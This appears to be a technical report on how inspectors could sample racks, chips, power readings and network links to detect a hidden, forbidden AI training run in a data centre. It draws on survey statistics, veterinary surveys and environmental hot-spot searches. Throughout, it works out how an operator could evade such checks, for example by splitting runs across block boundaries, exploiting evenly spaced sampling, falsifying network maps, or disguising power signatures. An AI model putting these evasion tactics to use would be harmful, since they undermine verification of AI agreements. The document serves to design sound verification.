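Plans with two, three or four chips per rack are cheaper than either of these over part of the range, so five isn't always the best number.

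| Chips read per rack | Racks needed | Total readings | Cheapest if reaching a rack costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 58 | Less than 0.6 readings |
| 2 | 36 | 72 | 0.6 to 2.1 |
| 3 | 29 | 87 | 2.1 to 5.7 |
| 4 | 26 | 104 | 5.7 to 8 |
| 5 | 24 | 120 | 8 to 41 |
| 72 | 22 | 1,584 | Never |

Reading all 72 chips is never the cheapest plan because eleven chips per rack also bring the number of racks down to 22.

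Packed placement is still the worst case for the inspector when evidence is patchy. The run's first few chips in a rack add more to the chance of a hit than later ones, so spreading the run across more racks helps the inspector. If the run half-filled its racks, the five-chip plan would need 17 racks instead of 24.

The gain from extra chips depends on the chips saving their snapshots independently. Shavit's firmware does this by having each chip save at its own random times. He also mentions an alternative in which a central server trusted by the verifier would tell the chips when to save. If the server triggered all the chips in a rack together, they would all have a snapshot or all lack one. Checking five chips would then be no better than checking one, and the inspector would again need 58 racks. A fault or tampering that disabled snapshots across a rack would have the same effect, unless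 the inspector could recognise it and treat it as evidence.

The patchiness mostly disappears over a longer period of use. After 30 days, sampling a second chip in each rack would reduce the number of racks needed only from 24 to 22.

### What it costs to reach a rack

Nobody has published how long it takes to reach a rack compared with reading a chip. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, which is about four per working day, or roughly two hours each. Walking to another rack in the same hall takes a few minutes, a small fraction of that time. On those figures, reading one chip per rack takes the least inspector time, even if the evidence is as patchy as in the example.

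Other arrangements would favour reading more chips per rack. If the operator had to halt a job and escort the inspector every time a rack was opened, reaching the rack might be as burdensome as taking several readings. Inspectors can also hardly remove fewer chips than a tray holds. If the operator ships trays of four chips to a neutral site, the other three chips arrive with the selected one, and reading them is worthwhile whenever the evidence might be patchy. With instruments that read a whole rack at once, the extra readings would take almost no additional effort.

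A high cost of access isn't enough by itself. If the run is packed and every chip carries evidence, a second chip from the same rack adds nothing, however expensive the trip was. Survey theory gives the same answer. Kalton and colleagues describe a simple rule for the best number of units to take from each cluster:

√[ C × (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ ]

Here C is the cost of adding a cluster divided by the cost of adding one more unit within a cluster. In their example, a new area costs 16 times as much as a new household and ρ is 0.05, so the rule gives about 17 households per area. With the same C, it gives between four and five chips per rack for a run that half-fills its racks, and between one and two when the racks are 89% full. As ρ approaches 1, the number of chips per rack falls to zero.

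When the calculated optimum is less than one unit per cluster, *Optimum Sample Sizes for Two-Stage Cluster Sampling* (2025) sets it to one. It measures whole clusters if the units within them differ more than the clusters differ from each other. Its examples have 25 clusters of 50 units, a budget of 100, and a cost of 10 per cluster and 1 per unit. If the units within each cluster are much alike, the best design takes about two units from each of eight clusters. If they vary widely, it takes about 17 from each of three or four.

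These rules are designed to give the most precise estimate of an average, so they are only approximate for a search. They also don't account for follow-up readings. An inspector who finds one incriminating chip can go back and read the rest of that rack, but doesn't need to do so for racks where the first chip was clean.

### Never opening the same rack twice

Repeated draws hardly matter among 100,800 chips. With only 1,400 racks, they are more common, and avoiding them brings a small gain.

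If a run uses 1% of the chips and is packed into 14 racks, an inspector needs to read 230 single chips for 90% detection under the baseline formula. Reading one chip in each of 212 different racks gives the same detection probability. For 99% detection, the inspector needs to read 459 single chips or one chip in each of 391 different racks.

The saving arises because a random sample of 230 chips falls in about 212 different racks on average. The other 18 chips come from racks the inspector has already sampled, where a second chip from a packed run gives the inspector no new information.

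For the run that uses 10% of the chips, the gain is negligible because the sample is so small compared with the number of racks. The inspector still needs 22 racks, and the chance of detection rises only from 90.2% to 90.3%.

Choosing different racks can't make detection less likely. By Maclaurin's inequality, sampling one random chip from each of n different racks, drawn at random, misses the run with probability at most (1 − q)ⁿ, however the run is placed. For racks of equal size, a sensible default is therefore to draw racks at random without repeats and read one random chip in each. The inspector adds more chips per rack only if the evidence is patchy and the racks are hard to reach.

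### How veterinarians search herds

Veterinary surveys are the closest well-developed example of this kind of search. A country that wants to export animals may have to show that its herds are free of a disease, but it can't test every animal. Diseases cluster the way training runs do. Few herds may be infected, but an infected herd often contains many sick animals.

In 1998, Cameron and Baldock published a method for planning such surveys in two stages. Kopacka, in *FFD*, a guide to software that the Austrian food safety agency developed for this purpose, explains how it works. The first step is to find the probability that a sample from one infected herd contains no animal that tests positive. For a herd of N animals of which d are infected, with n animals tested, it is

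Σ [ C(d, y) × C(N − d, n − y) ÷ C(N, n) ] × (1 − Se)ʸ

The sum runs over y, the possible number of infected animals in the sample, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The part in square brackets is the probability of drawing exactly y infected animals. Se is the test's sensitivity, the chance that it detects an infected animal, so (1 − Se)ʸ is the chance that it misses all y.

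Subtracting the result from 1 gives the herd sensitivity, the chance of recognising an infected herd. The second step applies the same formula to the whole country, with herds in place of animals and the herd sensitivity in place of Se. This gives the number of herds to visit.

The method can be applied to racks almost without changes.

| Herd survey | Inspection of an AI facility |
|---|---|
| Herd | Rack |
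| Animal | Chip |
| Infected animal | Chip that belongs to the run |
| Share of herds infected | Share of racks that the run touches |
| Share of animals infected within an infected herd | w |
| Sensitivity of the test | Chance that a chip in the run carries evidence |
| Herd sensitivity | Chance of recognising a rack that the run touches |
| Cost per herd and per animal | Cost of reaching a rack and of reading a chip |

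Kopacka's worked example uses simulated data for 15,287 sheep herds, modelled on Austria's. The survey has to detect the disease with 95% probability if 0.2% of herds are infected. A fifth of the animals in an infected herd are sick, and the test detects 90% of them. Visiting a herd costs 30 and testing an animal costs 7. If the survey tests the same number of animals in every herd, the cheapest plan is to test five animals in each of 1,830 herds, or the whole herd if it has fewer than five. Testing seven animals per herd would reduce the number of herds to 1,630 but cost more overall.

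Testing five animals per herd is worthwhile because one random animal from an infected herd tests positive only about 18% of the time (0.2 × 0.9), whereas one chip from a packed rack in the run is incriminating every time if all chips carry evidence. If only 39% of the chips have snapshots, a single chip from a packed rack will often miss the run too, so five readings per rack can also be worthwhile.

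Surveys of other diseases show the same pattern:

- Suresh, Ashwini and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis-guided sampling plan*, use Cameron and Baldock's formulas to plan a survey of 14 diseases in India, with 34,975 samples from 2,018 villages. For Q fever, with an estimated prevalence of 10%, the plan takes 21 to 25 samples per village. For swine influenza, at 30%, it takes nine or ten.
- *Epidemiological situation of bovine and bubaline tuberculosis in the state of Pará* assumes that 20% of the animals in an infected herd are infected and that the test detects 80% of them. The survey tested 20 animals on farms with 21 to 99 cows, and 40 on larger farms.
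- *A Cross-Sectional, Population-Based, Seroepidemiological Study of Rift Valley Fever* planned for herds that averaged 70 cattle, almost the number of chips in an NVL72 rack. Adding a herd cost 12 times as much as adding an animal, and the calculation gave 15 cattle in each of 88 herds.

The planning figures for the Rift Valley fever survey imply a ρ of about 0.06 for a herd, compared with 1 for a packed rack, though the survey aimed to measure how common infection was, not to find a single case. At the same cost ratio, it would be best to read only one chip in a packed rack.

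Another advantage of two-stage surveys is that they don't require a full list of chips. Kopacka notes that many countries have a register of farms but not of individual animals, but a two-stage survey needs a list of animals only for the herds it visits. No central registry of AI chips exists yet either. An inspector inside a facility could list the racks by walking through it, choose some at random, and identify the chips only in those. This wouldn't find chips in a building or room that the operator had concealed.

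### Where the comparison with herds breaks down

A veterinarian can estimate the share of sick animals in an infected herd from earlier outbreaks. *Sample size calculations for disease freedom and prevalence estimation surveys* also lets that share vary between infected herds. The equivalent figure for racks is w, which the operator chooses, so past data on w are a poor basis for an inspection plan. Because packing is provably the worst case, the verifier can plan without such data, provided it knows how likely a chip in the run is to carry evidence.

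False positives also need different treatment. The tuberculosis test in the Pará survey wrongly flags about one healthy animal in 200, so the survey counted a large herd as infected only if at least two animals tested positive. Kopacka's software assumes no false positives because a vet will retest any animal that tests positive. Shavit's scheme is closer to Kopacka's approach. The transcript check would clear a lawful run, so the inspector can follow up every suspicious chip instead of waiting for a second one in the same rack.

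Veterinarians can also save effort by concentrating on the farms most at risk. In *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling*, Blickenstorfer, Schwermer and colleagues (2011) selected Swiss cattle farms by their risk factors for bringing in a disease. For one cattle virus, they needed to sample 1,241 farms to have a 99% chance of detecting it if 0.2% of herds were infected. The baseline formula gives about 2,300 farms for random selection with a perfect herd test.

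The same approach is riskier against an operator who knows the selection rule, because the operator could move a training run to racks that inspectors consider unlikely, whereas a virus doesn't move to the farms they consider safe. The verifier could still sample racks with the fastest connections or the highest power use more heavily, as long as every other rack kept a reasonable chance of selection. If the verifier used half of the draws for suspicious racks and half for the whole building, only the second half could detect a run that avoided the suspicious racks. Keeping the 90% guarantee against such a run would take 22 draws from the whole building, plus the targeted draws.

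## Spreading the sample across the network

Knowledge of the network can help even a verifier who has no idea which racks are suspicious. Chips drawn at random from the whole building are spread unevenly. If the building has 20 equal parts and the verifier draws 20 chips, about seven parts get no draw, while others get two or three. A run that sits in one or two neighbouring parts can be missed, so the verifier does better by spreading the draws evenly across the parts.

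Suppose the verifier lists the 1,400 racks in network order, so that racks sharing a switch are next to one another. The verifier then uses stratified sampling, cutting the list into 20 blocks of 70 racks and drawing one chip at random from each block.

If the hypothetical run occupies 140 consecutive racks, it always fills at least one block. If it starts partway through a block, it has fewer than 70 racks there, and the remaining racks, more than 70, are enough to fill the next block. Every chip in a full block belongs to the run, so the 20 draws are certain to find it. Twenty independent draws from the whole building would find it 88% of the time.

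With fewer and larger blocks, the run may not fill any of them. It is then hardest to find when it lies across the boundary between two blocks, with half of its racks on each side. If there are n blocks, the run makes up nq ÷ 2 of each of those two, and both draws miss it with probability

(1 − nq ÷ 2)²

The formula holds for up to 2 ÷ q blocks, where the chance of a miss reaches zero.

| Detection of a contiguous run | Draws, one per block | For q = 10% | Independent draws for q = 10% |
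|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.37 ÷ q | 14 | 22 |
| 99% | 1.8 ÷ q | 18 | 44 |
| Certain | 2 ÷ q | 20 | No number is enough |

No published work appears to apply stratified sampling to AI chips in this way, so the figures for racks are new calculations. They assume that the run uses every chip in its racks and that each of those chips carries evidence. 20 draws find the run at least 98% of the time if the operator keeps two spare trays in each rack, and nearly 99% of the time if only 95% of the run's chips hold a snapshot.

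### Why blocks never do worse

The gain from using blocks depends on the run being contiguous, which the verifier can't know in advance. But even if the run is scattered, one draw from each of several equal blocks is at least as likely to find it as the same number of independent draws.

1. Divide the facility into n equal blocks, and let qᵢ be the share of the chips in block i that belong to the run. Since the blocks are equal, the average of the qᵢ is q.
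2. A random chip from block i misses the run with probability 1 − qᵢ. The verifier draws independently in each block, so all n draws miss with probability (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ).
3. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, the product of n non-negative numbers is at most their average raised to the power n. The average of the factors in step 2 is 1 − q, so the probability of a miss is at most (1 − q)ⁿ, the baseline.
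4. The two are equal only if the run takes the same share of every block.

Software testers know this result well, because a program may have billions of possible inputs, only a few of which make it fail, and the tester wants to hit at least one of those. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, trace the theorem for equal blocks to a 1991 paper by Weyuker and Jeng. They also give a version for unequal blocks, in which the guarantee holds if the number of draws from each block is proportional to its size. No other allocation provides the guarantee for every possible pattern of failures.

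Chen and colleagues describe one set of trials, on published programs with deliberately planted errors, in which equal blocks improved on random testing by 7.5% on average and by 27% at best. In another set, a related method that picks each new test far from the earlier ones needed up to 50% fewer tests to find the first failure in nine of 12 programs. The gain was negligible in the other three, where the failing inputs were scattered singly.

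### Breaking the run into pieces

An operator can cancel the benefit of spreading the sample by dividing the run evenly among the blocks, with seven of its 140 racks in each of the 20 blocks. The run can still fill whole racks and use the fast links inside them, but more of its traffic has to cross slower parts of the network. The chance of detection then falls to 88%, the same as for independent draws, and no other arrangement can lower it further.

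Splitting the run into a few large pieces only partly achieves this. The table gives the lowest chance of detection with 20 draws, one per block, when the operator places every piece across a block boundary.

| Equal pieces | Racks in each piece | Lowest chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 100% |
| 2 | 70 | 94% |
| 4 | 35 | 90% |
| 10 | 14 | 88% |

To place pieces this way, the operator has to know where the block boundaries are. The verifier can make them unpredictable by treating the list as a ring, with the last rack next to the first, and making the first cut at a random point. The blocks remain equal, so the guarantee still holds. A run in two pieces of 70 racks then escapes at most about 3% of the time, instead of 6%. The random cut doesn't help against a run that uses a group of seven racks every 70 racks, because every possible block then contains exactly seven of the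 run's racks.

### Evenly spaced samples

The verifier can keep the draws apart more simply by spacing them evenly, which is called systematic sampling. It picks a starting rack at random, takes every 140th rack from there, and reads one chip in each. Ten samples cover the whole list, and any training run that fills 140 consecutive racks includes at least one of them. Systematic sampling therefore detects a contiguous run by reading half as many chips as the 20-block design.

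However, only the starting rack is random. An operator who expects this plan can divide the list into ten stretches of 140 racks and place the run at the same 14 positions in each. All ten samples then hit the run if the starting rack falls on one of those positions, and all ten miss otherwise.

| Ten samples | Run in 140 consecutive racks | Run at the same position in every stretch |
|---|---|---|
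| Independent draws from the whole building | 65% | 65% |
| One independent draw in each of ten blocks | At least 75% | 65% |
| Evenly spaced from one random start | 100% | 10% |

Taking more samples doesn't solve the problem if the operator can predict the spacing. If the verifier samples 20 racks spaced 70 apart, the operator can use the same seven positions in each stretch of 70, and the chance of detection is 10%, the same as with one sample.

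*Statistical Methods for Environmental Pollution Monitoring* (Gilbert, 1987) describes the same failure in a setting where nobody is trying to hide anything. If pollution rises and falls in a 30-day cycle and a technician measures it every 30 days, every reading is the same, so the whole series gives no more information than a single reading. Gilbert also cites a study of airborne particles that got good results from sampling every third day but cautioned against a seven-day interval, because every sample would then fall on the same day of the week.

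AI facilities also have repeating layouts, which can bias a sample taken at regular intervals. Suppose the verifier numbers the chips rack by rack and samples every 5,040th, starting from a random chip. With 72 chips per rack, that interval is exactly 70 racks, so every sample comes from the same slot in its rack. If the operator keeps the last two trays of each rack (8 chips) as spares, there is an 8 ÷ 72, or 11%, chance that all the samples land in spare trays and miss the run, however large it is.

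When there's no time to study a possible cycle beforehand, Gilbert suggests stratified random sampling with many strata. For racks, the verifier should likewise make a new random draw within each block. A sample of ten chips is then no longer certain to catch a contiguous run, but the arrangement that cut the chance of detection to 10% no longer does so.

### The search for buried waste

Environmental surveyors have a method for finding a compact target whose position is unknown. Davidson traces it in *ELIPGRID-PC* (1994) to tables that Singer and Wickman published in 1969 to help geologists find mineral deposits. Singer turned the method into a computer program in 1972. In *Detecting hot spots at hazardous-waste sites* (1984), Zirschky and Gilbert adapted it to find small, highly contaminated areas, which surveyors call hot spots.

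The surveyor takes samples at the crossing points of a grid. The spacing depends on the smallest hot spot that matters and the acceptable chance of missing it. In Gilbert's example, a square grid needs a spacing of 180 cm to limit the chance of missing a circular hot spot with a radius of 100 cm to 10%. Being certain to find it would take a spacing of about 141 cm, and so about 60% more samples.

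The pattern of the grid makes little difference. Singer (1975), in *Relative efficiencies of square and triangular grids*, found a triangular grid at most 6% more efficient than a square one with the same number of points, measured by the chance of at least one hit. The two were equally efficient for targets that the grid was certain to hit.

The smallest target determines the block size in a data centre as well. A verifier needs blocks about half as long as a contiguous run to be certain of finding it. If the rule also covered runs of 5,040 chips in 70 racks, the verifier would need 40 blocks of 35 racks. Gilbert advises a surveyor who doesn't know the shape of a hot spot to assume a narrow ellipse, because a grid is more likely to miss a narrow one. Similarly, a verifier who doesn't know how many pieces a run is split into should plan for many.

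The comparison fails because an operator, unlike a source of pollution, can choose a location to avoid detection. *Detecting Hot Spots*, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), lists the assumptions behind PNNL's software for such surveys, including that the hot spot is equally likely to be anywhere in the area and that the grid has a random starting point. These two assumptions are enough for a chemical spill, but against an operator who knows the spacing, a random starting point leaves the 10% chance calculated above. Gilbert reports advice that suits this case better, which is to drill at random locations if clusters of waste may follow an unknown but regular pattern.

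A clean result also means something different for a verifier than for a surveyor. Gilbert calculates that if a hot spot had an even chance of existing and the grid would miss it 10% of the time, a clean survey leaves a 9% chance that it is there. A surveyor can base the initial probability on the site's history, but a verifier has no fixed probability to start from, because an operator decides whether to start a forbidden run partly by looking at the inspection plan.

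### What counts as a map of the network

To put racks in network order, the verifier needs to know how the cables run and how the switches are configured. In a tree-shaped network, the verifier lists the buildings, then the pods within each building, then the racks attached to each switch within a pod. This places racks that can exchange data quickly close together in the list.

A floor plan is a poor substitute for a network map, especially where optical switches connect the racks. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that before Google adopted these switches, a job of 128 chips had to wait until 128 contiguous chips were idle. Mirrors in the switches can now regroup the racks within milliseconds, so racks grouped together for one job may be separated for the next.

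Boardfly, another Google network, doesn't need new switch settings within a pod. *Shiftfly* (2026) explains that up to 36 of its groups of chips connect directly to one another, so a job can use any combination of them.

Inside such a pod, the verifier can't use the order of the racks to predict where a run will be. The racks it uses may still be full, since *RingStitch* (2026) notes that some TPU-style systems give a job either space within a single rack or a set of completely free racks. The best block is then the whole pod. The hypothetical facility would have 11 pods the size of Google's Ironwood, and a tightly packed run of 10,080 chips would fill one of them. Eleven draws, one from each pod, would be certain to find the run, whichever racks the scheduler had joined.

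Spare racks weaken this slightly. Jouppi and colleagues explain that an Ironwood pod can run four jobs of 2,048 chips and still keep 16 of its 144 racks as spares. If the run left 16 racks free in its main pod and put the rest of its chips in a second pod, the 11 draws would find it 91% of the time.

### Who supplies the map and how to check it

The operator has to supply the map because nobody else has one. Avellar and Grunewald propose a similar step for export inspections, in which the company would upload a facility layout or rack map and an inventory with serial numbers before a visit. Their inspectors only check whether the chips are in the right place, so a rack map is enough. A verifier looking for a training run would also need the cabling records and switch settings, and the operator would have to commit to them before the sample is drawn.

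An inspector can check the map by picking racks at random, following their cables to the switches, and comparing the result with each rack's declared position. Switches also usually record which device is connected to each port, and timing an exchange of data between two racks shows roughly how fast their connection is.

A map that hides a contiguous run has to be false in many places. Suppose the run fills two of the 20 blocks, and the operator wants the declared map to show seven of the run's racks in every block. Fourteen of those racks can keep their true positions, but the operator has to swap the other 126 with racks from other blocks on the map. That makes 252 of the 1,400 entries false, or 18%. Tracing the cables of 12 random racks would have about a 91% chance of exposing at least one false entry.

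Optical switches are harder to check because their settings on the day of the visit may differ from last month's. The verifier would need a record of past settings that the operator couldn't alter. Devices that intercept traffic between chips could provide an independent check, but Baker and colleagues list designing and manufacturing suitable ones among the open problems.

An agreement could also fix the boundaries in hardware. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips to prevent large runs. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a very slow connection to anything outside, enough to serve text to users but too little for efficient training. Similar limits around a pod or a building would give a verifier boundaries that the operator couldn't redraw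 in software.

### What a false map costs

If the network map is false, the verifier loses only the gain from spreading the sample, as long as the list of racks is complete and the block sizes are correct. The proof applies to any division into equal blocks, even one unrelated to the network. *PSALM* (Zhou, Poon and colleagues, 2025) describes the same property in software testing, where proportional sampling is never worse than random sampling, however the tester divides up the inputs.

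A verifier that trusts the map might inspect too few chips. With 14 draws, one per block, a contiguous run has at most a 9% chance of escaping detection. If the map is false and the run is spread evenly over the blocks, that chance is 23%. A cautious verifier would set the number of draws by the baseline and treat any gain from the map as extra. For example, one draw from each of 25 blocks of 56 racks would be certain to detect a contiguous run and would have a 93% chance of detecting any other packed run.

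False block sizes are more harmful. Suppose the verifier believes the facility has 20 equal halls and draws one chip from each, but ten of the halls hold 105 racks each and the other ten hold 35 each. If the operator spreads the run evenly over the larger halls, it occupies 13% of each, and the 20 draws find it 76% of the time, compared with 88% for independent draws. The verifier can avoid this by counting the racks in each hall and setting the number of draws there in proportion to the count.

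### Pods, buildings and sites

A verifier can use a facility's natural divisions as blocks instead of dividing up a list. The table compares these divisions for the hypothetical run, assuming that the 1,400 racks are split equally among four buildings and that the run occupies as few blocks as possible in each case.

| Blocks | Total draws | Chance of detection | Same number of independent draws |
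|---|---|---|---|
| 175 pods of 576 chips | 175 | Certain | Over 99.9% |
| 33 pods of up to 3,072 chips | 33 | Certain | 97% |
| 20 blocks in network order | 20 | Certain | 88% |
| 11 pods of up to 9,216 chips | 11 | Certain | 69% |
| 4 buildings, 5 draws in each | 20 | 92% | 88% |

Drawing one chip from each small pod takes far more draws than are needed to detect a run of this size. It would suit a rule with a much lower threshold, because it is certain to find a run that fills a single pod of 576 chips. The same number of independent draws, 175, would find such a run 63% of the time.

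The 20 blocks in network order depend on the most doubtful assumption, that the run's racks are consecutive in the list. On a network with pods of eight racks, a scheduler might give the run whichever 18 pods were free. If those pods lay in 18 different blocks, the chance of detection would be 88%, no better than for independent draws, even though the operator hadn't tried to hide anything. Large pods avoid this problem because a big run has to fill at least one of them, wherever the pods are.

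Spreading the sample across buildings gives a smaller gain, because the run takes up only 40% of its building. But an inspector can see which building a rack is in, so this design needs no network map. Splitting the run between two buildings reduces detection from 92% to 89%.

The same reasoning applies to an operator with several sites. Suppose it has ten sites of 100,800 chips each, and the run of 10,080 chips is at one of them. Drawing 22 chips at each site finds the run 90% of the time, and 220 independent draws from all the sites together find it 89% of the time. Dividing the draws evenly among the sites hardly matters here because the run takes up only a tenth of its site. If the run filled an entire site, one draw at each site would be certain to find it, while ten independent draws from all the sites together would find it 65% of the time.

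Some runs occupy parts of several sites. Jouppi and colleagues report that Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several pods of 8,960 chips in more than one data centre. A run like that might take up a small part of each site but fill the pods it uses. One draw per pod would then catch it, but one draw per site might not.

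## What can be read from a rack or a network link

Reading whole racks wasted effort in the earlier calculations because every chip needed a separate reading. But a single power meter on a rack's supply cable covers all 72 chips in the rack, and a device on a network link can copy traffic from an entire pod. The extra chips then add almost no effort, but such an instrument may not reveal a run that uses only a few of the chips it covers.

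Let S(w) be the sensitivity of a reading, the chance that it reveals the run in a rack where the run occupies a share w of the chips. If the run takes the same share of every rack it touches, it touches q ÷ w of the racks. One reading of a randomly chosen rack then reveals the run with probability

q × S(w) ÷ w

For a check of one random chip, S(w) is w, and the result is the baseline q. A group reading beats a single-chip check if S(w) is higher than w and does worse if it is lower. Since the operator chooses w, the verifier has to plan for the value of w at which S(w) ÷ w is smallest. No published work appears to describe readings of AI racks in this way, so the calculations with S(w) are new.

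### Pulling out a tray

In a liquid-cooled rack, coolant flows through metal plates on top of the chips, and a technician can pull out a tray after disconnecting its coolant, power and data lines. Removing a single chip would mean opening the tray and detaching the plate, which risks leaks and damage. On a Vera Rubin NVL72, the unit of sampling is therefore a tray of four chips, and the hypothetical facility has 25,200 trays.

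A packed run fills 2,520 of these trays, so an inspector needs to sample 22 trays, or 88 chips, for a 90% chance of detecting it. Checking the other three chips in each tray helps only if some of the run's chips lack evidence. If 39% of them hold a snapshot, as in the earlier example, a tray of four has at least one chip with a snapshot 86% of the time. The inspector then needs 26 trays, compared with 58 chips if they are sampled singly.

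Pulling out a tray cuts its power, which erases the chips' working memory. The inspector can then read only what the chips have saved in permanent storage, such as the hashes in Shavit's scheme. Removal also stops any job that is using the tray. If one lawful job filled the building, removing 22 trays at different times would interrupt it 22 times, about as many interruptions as unexpected faults caused in three days of Meta's Llama 3 training run. Removing them all at once would interrupt it only once.

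An inspector could instead test a server's memory without removing the tray. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya describes a "memory challenge". The verifier's device requests a random piece of the data that the operator says a server holds, and times the response. A server can read its own memory in at most 0.2 microseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes one to two microseconds. If a hidden run had filled the memory with its own weights, the server would have to fetch the data from elsewhere and would respond too late. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's, and most existing methods need a probe very close to the memory.

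### Power readings

Training also produces a pattern in power draw. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) explains that the chips in a large run all calculate at the same time and then exchange results, drawing less power during the exchange. This cycle repeats about once a second, so the power draw rises and falls in a regular pulse. Chips that answer users' questions have no such pulse, because the mix of requests changes at every step.

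In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current in a chip's power cables ten million times a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Training was easiest to recognise during the part of each step when the chip updates the weights.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that detects training from nine counters built into Nvidia chips, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Software can read these counters once a second without slowing the job. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented 20 families of disguise for training and retrained the classifier to recognise them.

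Kimpson and colleagues simulated a power meter at the input of a whole facility. They used a method from sonar that tracks a signal as its frequency drifts, because the pulses in a real training run's power draw speed up and slow down.

| Study | Where it measures | What it was tested on | Undisguised training | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Power cables of one chip | Real hardware, one chip | 97% accuracy in telling training, inference and other work apart | The four disguises cost 28% to 69% of the run's speed |
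| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters inside each chip | Real servers with up to 8 chips | 98.2% accuracy | 43% to 87% accuracy on the hardest workloads |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power input of a facility | Simulated data | Detects at least 96% of five-minute windows | Detects 87% of runs within a day against the best disguise |

None of these studies measured a rack of 72 chips, and *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* also used a single chip. The closest evidence comes from engineers who wanted to fit more servers onto the same power supply. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites their measurements of cloud data centre hardware, from single chips to racks and rows. Training came within about 3% of the maximum rated power, because its chips peak at the same time, while inference left about 21% unused. Training and inference therefore also differ when many chips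 are measured together, but nobody has published how reliably a rack meter can distinguish them.

The meters already installed in racks may not be good enough for detection. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) describes the data from rack power units as coarse-grained. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over half a second or less. Averaging over a full second mostly cancelled out the pulse, so detection fell to 32%.

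The type of instrument also determines whom the verifier has to trust. The verifier can own an external meter, and the operator only has to let someone install and guard it. Readings from the chip's own counters pass through software that the operator controls, so Rahman and Tajdari assume an added hardware mechanism that stops the operator from falsifying them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) avoids that assumption by giving the chip test calculations and timing them, which shows how busy the chip is without trusted firmware.

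A single power reading flagged as training is a reason for an inspector to pull a tray, but it doesn't prove a violation. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flags about 3% of other work as training, so a sample of 22 chips in a facility with no training would produce at least one false alarm about half the time. Kimpson and colleagues list several lawful sources of a pulse similar to that of training, including a chip's own power management and servers that process long prompts in batches. Training below the compute threshold, which is permitted, also pulses.

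An operator can disguise a training run by varying the amount of work in each step so that the power pulse is no longer regular. This was the best disguise that Kimpson and colleagues found, but in a trial with a small language model, the disguised run needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. A battery between the chips and the meter could hide the pulse without extra compute, and some operators may install one anyway to protect the grid. The verifier would then have to put a meter between the battery and the chips.

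### When the meter needs half a rack

A power meter works best when the run accounts for most of the load behind it. Kimpson and colleagues tested shares from 90% down to 20% and detected every simulated run in that range. The hypothetical run uses only 10% of the facility's chips, so their results don't show that a single meter at the main power input would detect it. If the run sits in one of four equal buildings, each with its own meter, it uses 40% of the chips in that building, which is within the range they tested. In a packed run, a meter on one of the run's racks measures only that run's power.

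Moving the meters closer to the chips helps only if the operator has concentrated the run in some of the racks. If the operator spreads the run evenly, a run that draws a tenth of the site's power makes up a tenth of the load at every level, from the main input down to a single rack.

A training run is harder to detect when it uses fewer of a rack's chips. Kimpson and colleagues note that the combined pulse of chips working in step grows in proportion to their number, while the combined fluctuations of independent chips grow only with the square root of theirs. As a rough example, suppose one training chip's pulse is as strong as the fluctuation of one chip doing other work. If the run has 36 of the 72 chips in a rack, the pulse has a strength of 36 and the fluctuations √36, or 6. If the run has only seven chips, the pulse has a strength of 7 and the fluctuations about 8. Longer observation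 can recover a weak pulse, but a short reading could easily miss it.

To see how this affects a sampling plan, suppose that a rack meter always detects training when at least half of the rack's chips are doing it, and never when fewer are. Then S(w) is 1 for w ≥ 0.5 and 0 for w < 0.5. The threshold of one half is an assumption, since nobody has measured the real limit.

| Run's chips in each rack it uses | Racks touched | Racks to meter for 90% detection | Racks to open for 90% detection, one chip each |
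|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 140 | 22 | 22 |
| 64 | 158 | 20 | 22 |
| 36 | 280 | 11 | 22 |
| 35 | 288 | No number is enough | 22 |
| 7 or 8 | 1,400 | No number is enough | 22 |

An operator who knows the limit can evade the meters without spreading the run very thinly. Using 32 chips (eight whole trays) in each rack would keep the tensor-parallel groups together and spread the run over 315 racks, and metering all 1,400 racks would still not detect it. The smallest value of S(w) ÷ w is zero, so metering cannot guarantee any chance of detecting an operator who plans around it.

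The verifier can close this gap by having the inspector read one random chip in each sampled rack as well as metering the rack. Sampling 22 racks then gives at least a 90% chance of detecting the run, however the operator arranges it, and the metering can only raise that chance.

Meters are more useful when every rack has one permanently. If none of them shows training, the operator can have at most 35 of the run's chips in any rack, so the run must be spread over at least 288 racks. That rules out the packed placement, which was the worst case for the inspector. The inspector can then reach 90% detection by reading three chips in each of 12 racks, compared with one chip in each of 22 racks. This takes 36 readings instead of 22 but opens about half as many racks, which is worthwhile where getting access to racks is the main burden.

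### Taps on network links

A network tap copies the traffic on a link without interrupting it. On an optical link, a tap can be as simple as a piece of fused glass fibre that diverts 5% or 10% of the light. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates the cost of parts for taps at each level of a data centre, but not the cost of the physical security that would keep an operator from routing cables around them.

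| Tapped links | Cost as a share of the facility | Traffic the tap can copy |
|---|---|---|
| Facility to the outside world | Less than 0.01% | Instructions, users' prompts and the model's answers |
| Chips to storage | 0.3% to 0.5% | Training data, and weights that the chips load or save |
| Between pods | About 0.2% | Corrections that copies of the model exchange in training |
| Optical links inside pods | Up to 1.5% | Also traffic between parts of one copy |
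| Copper links inside racks | No estimate | Tensor-parallel traffic |

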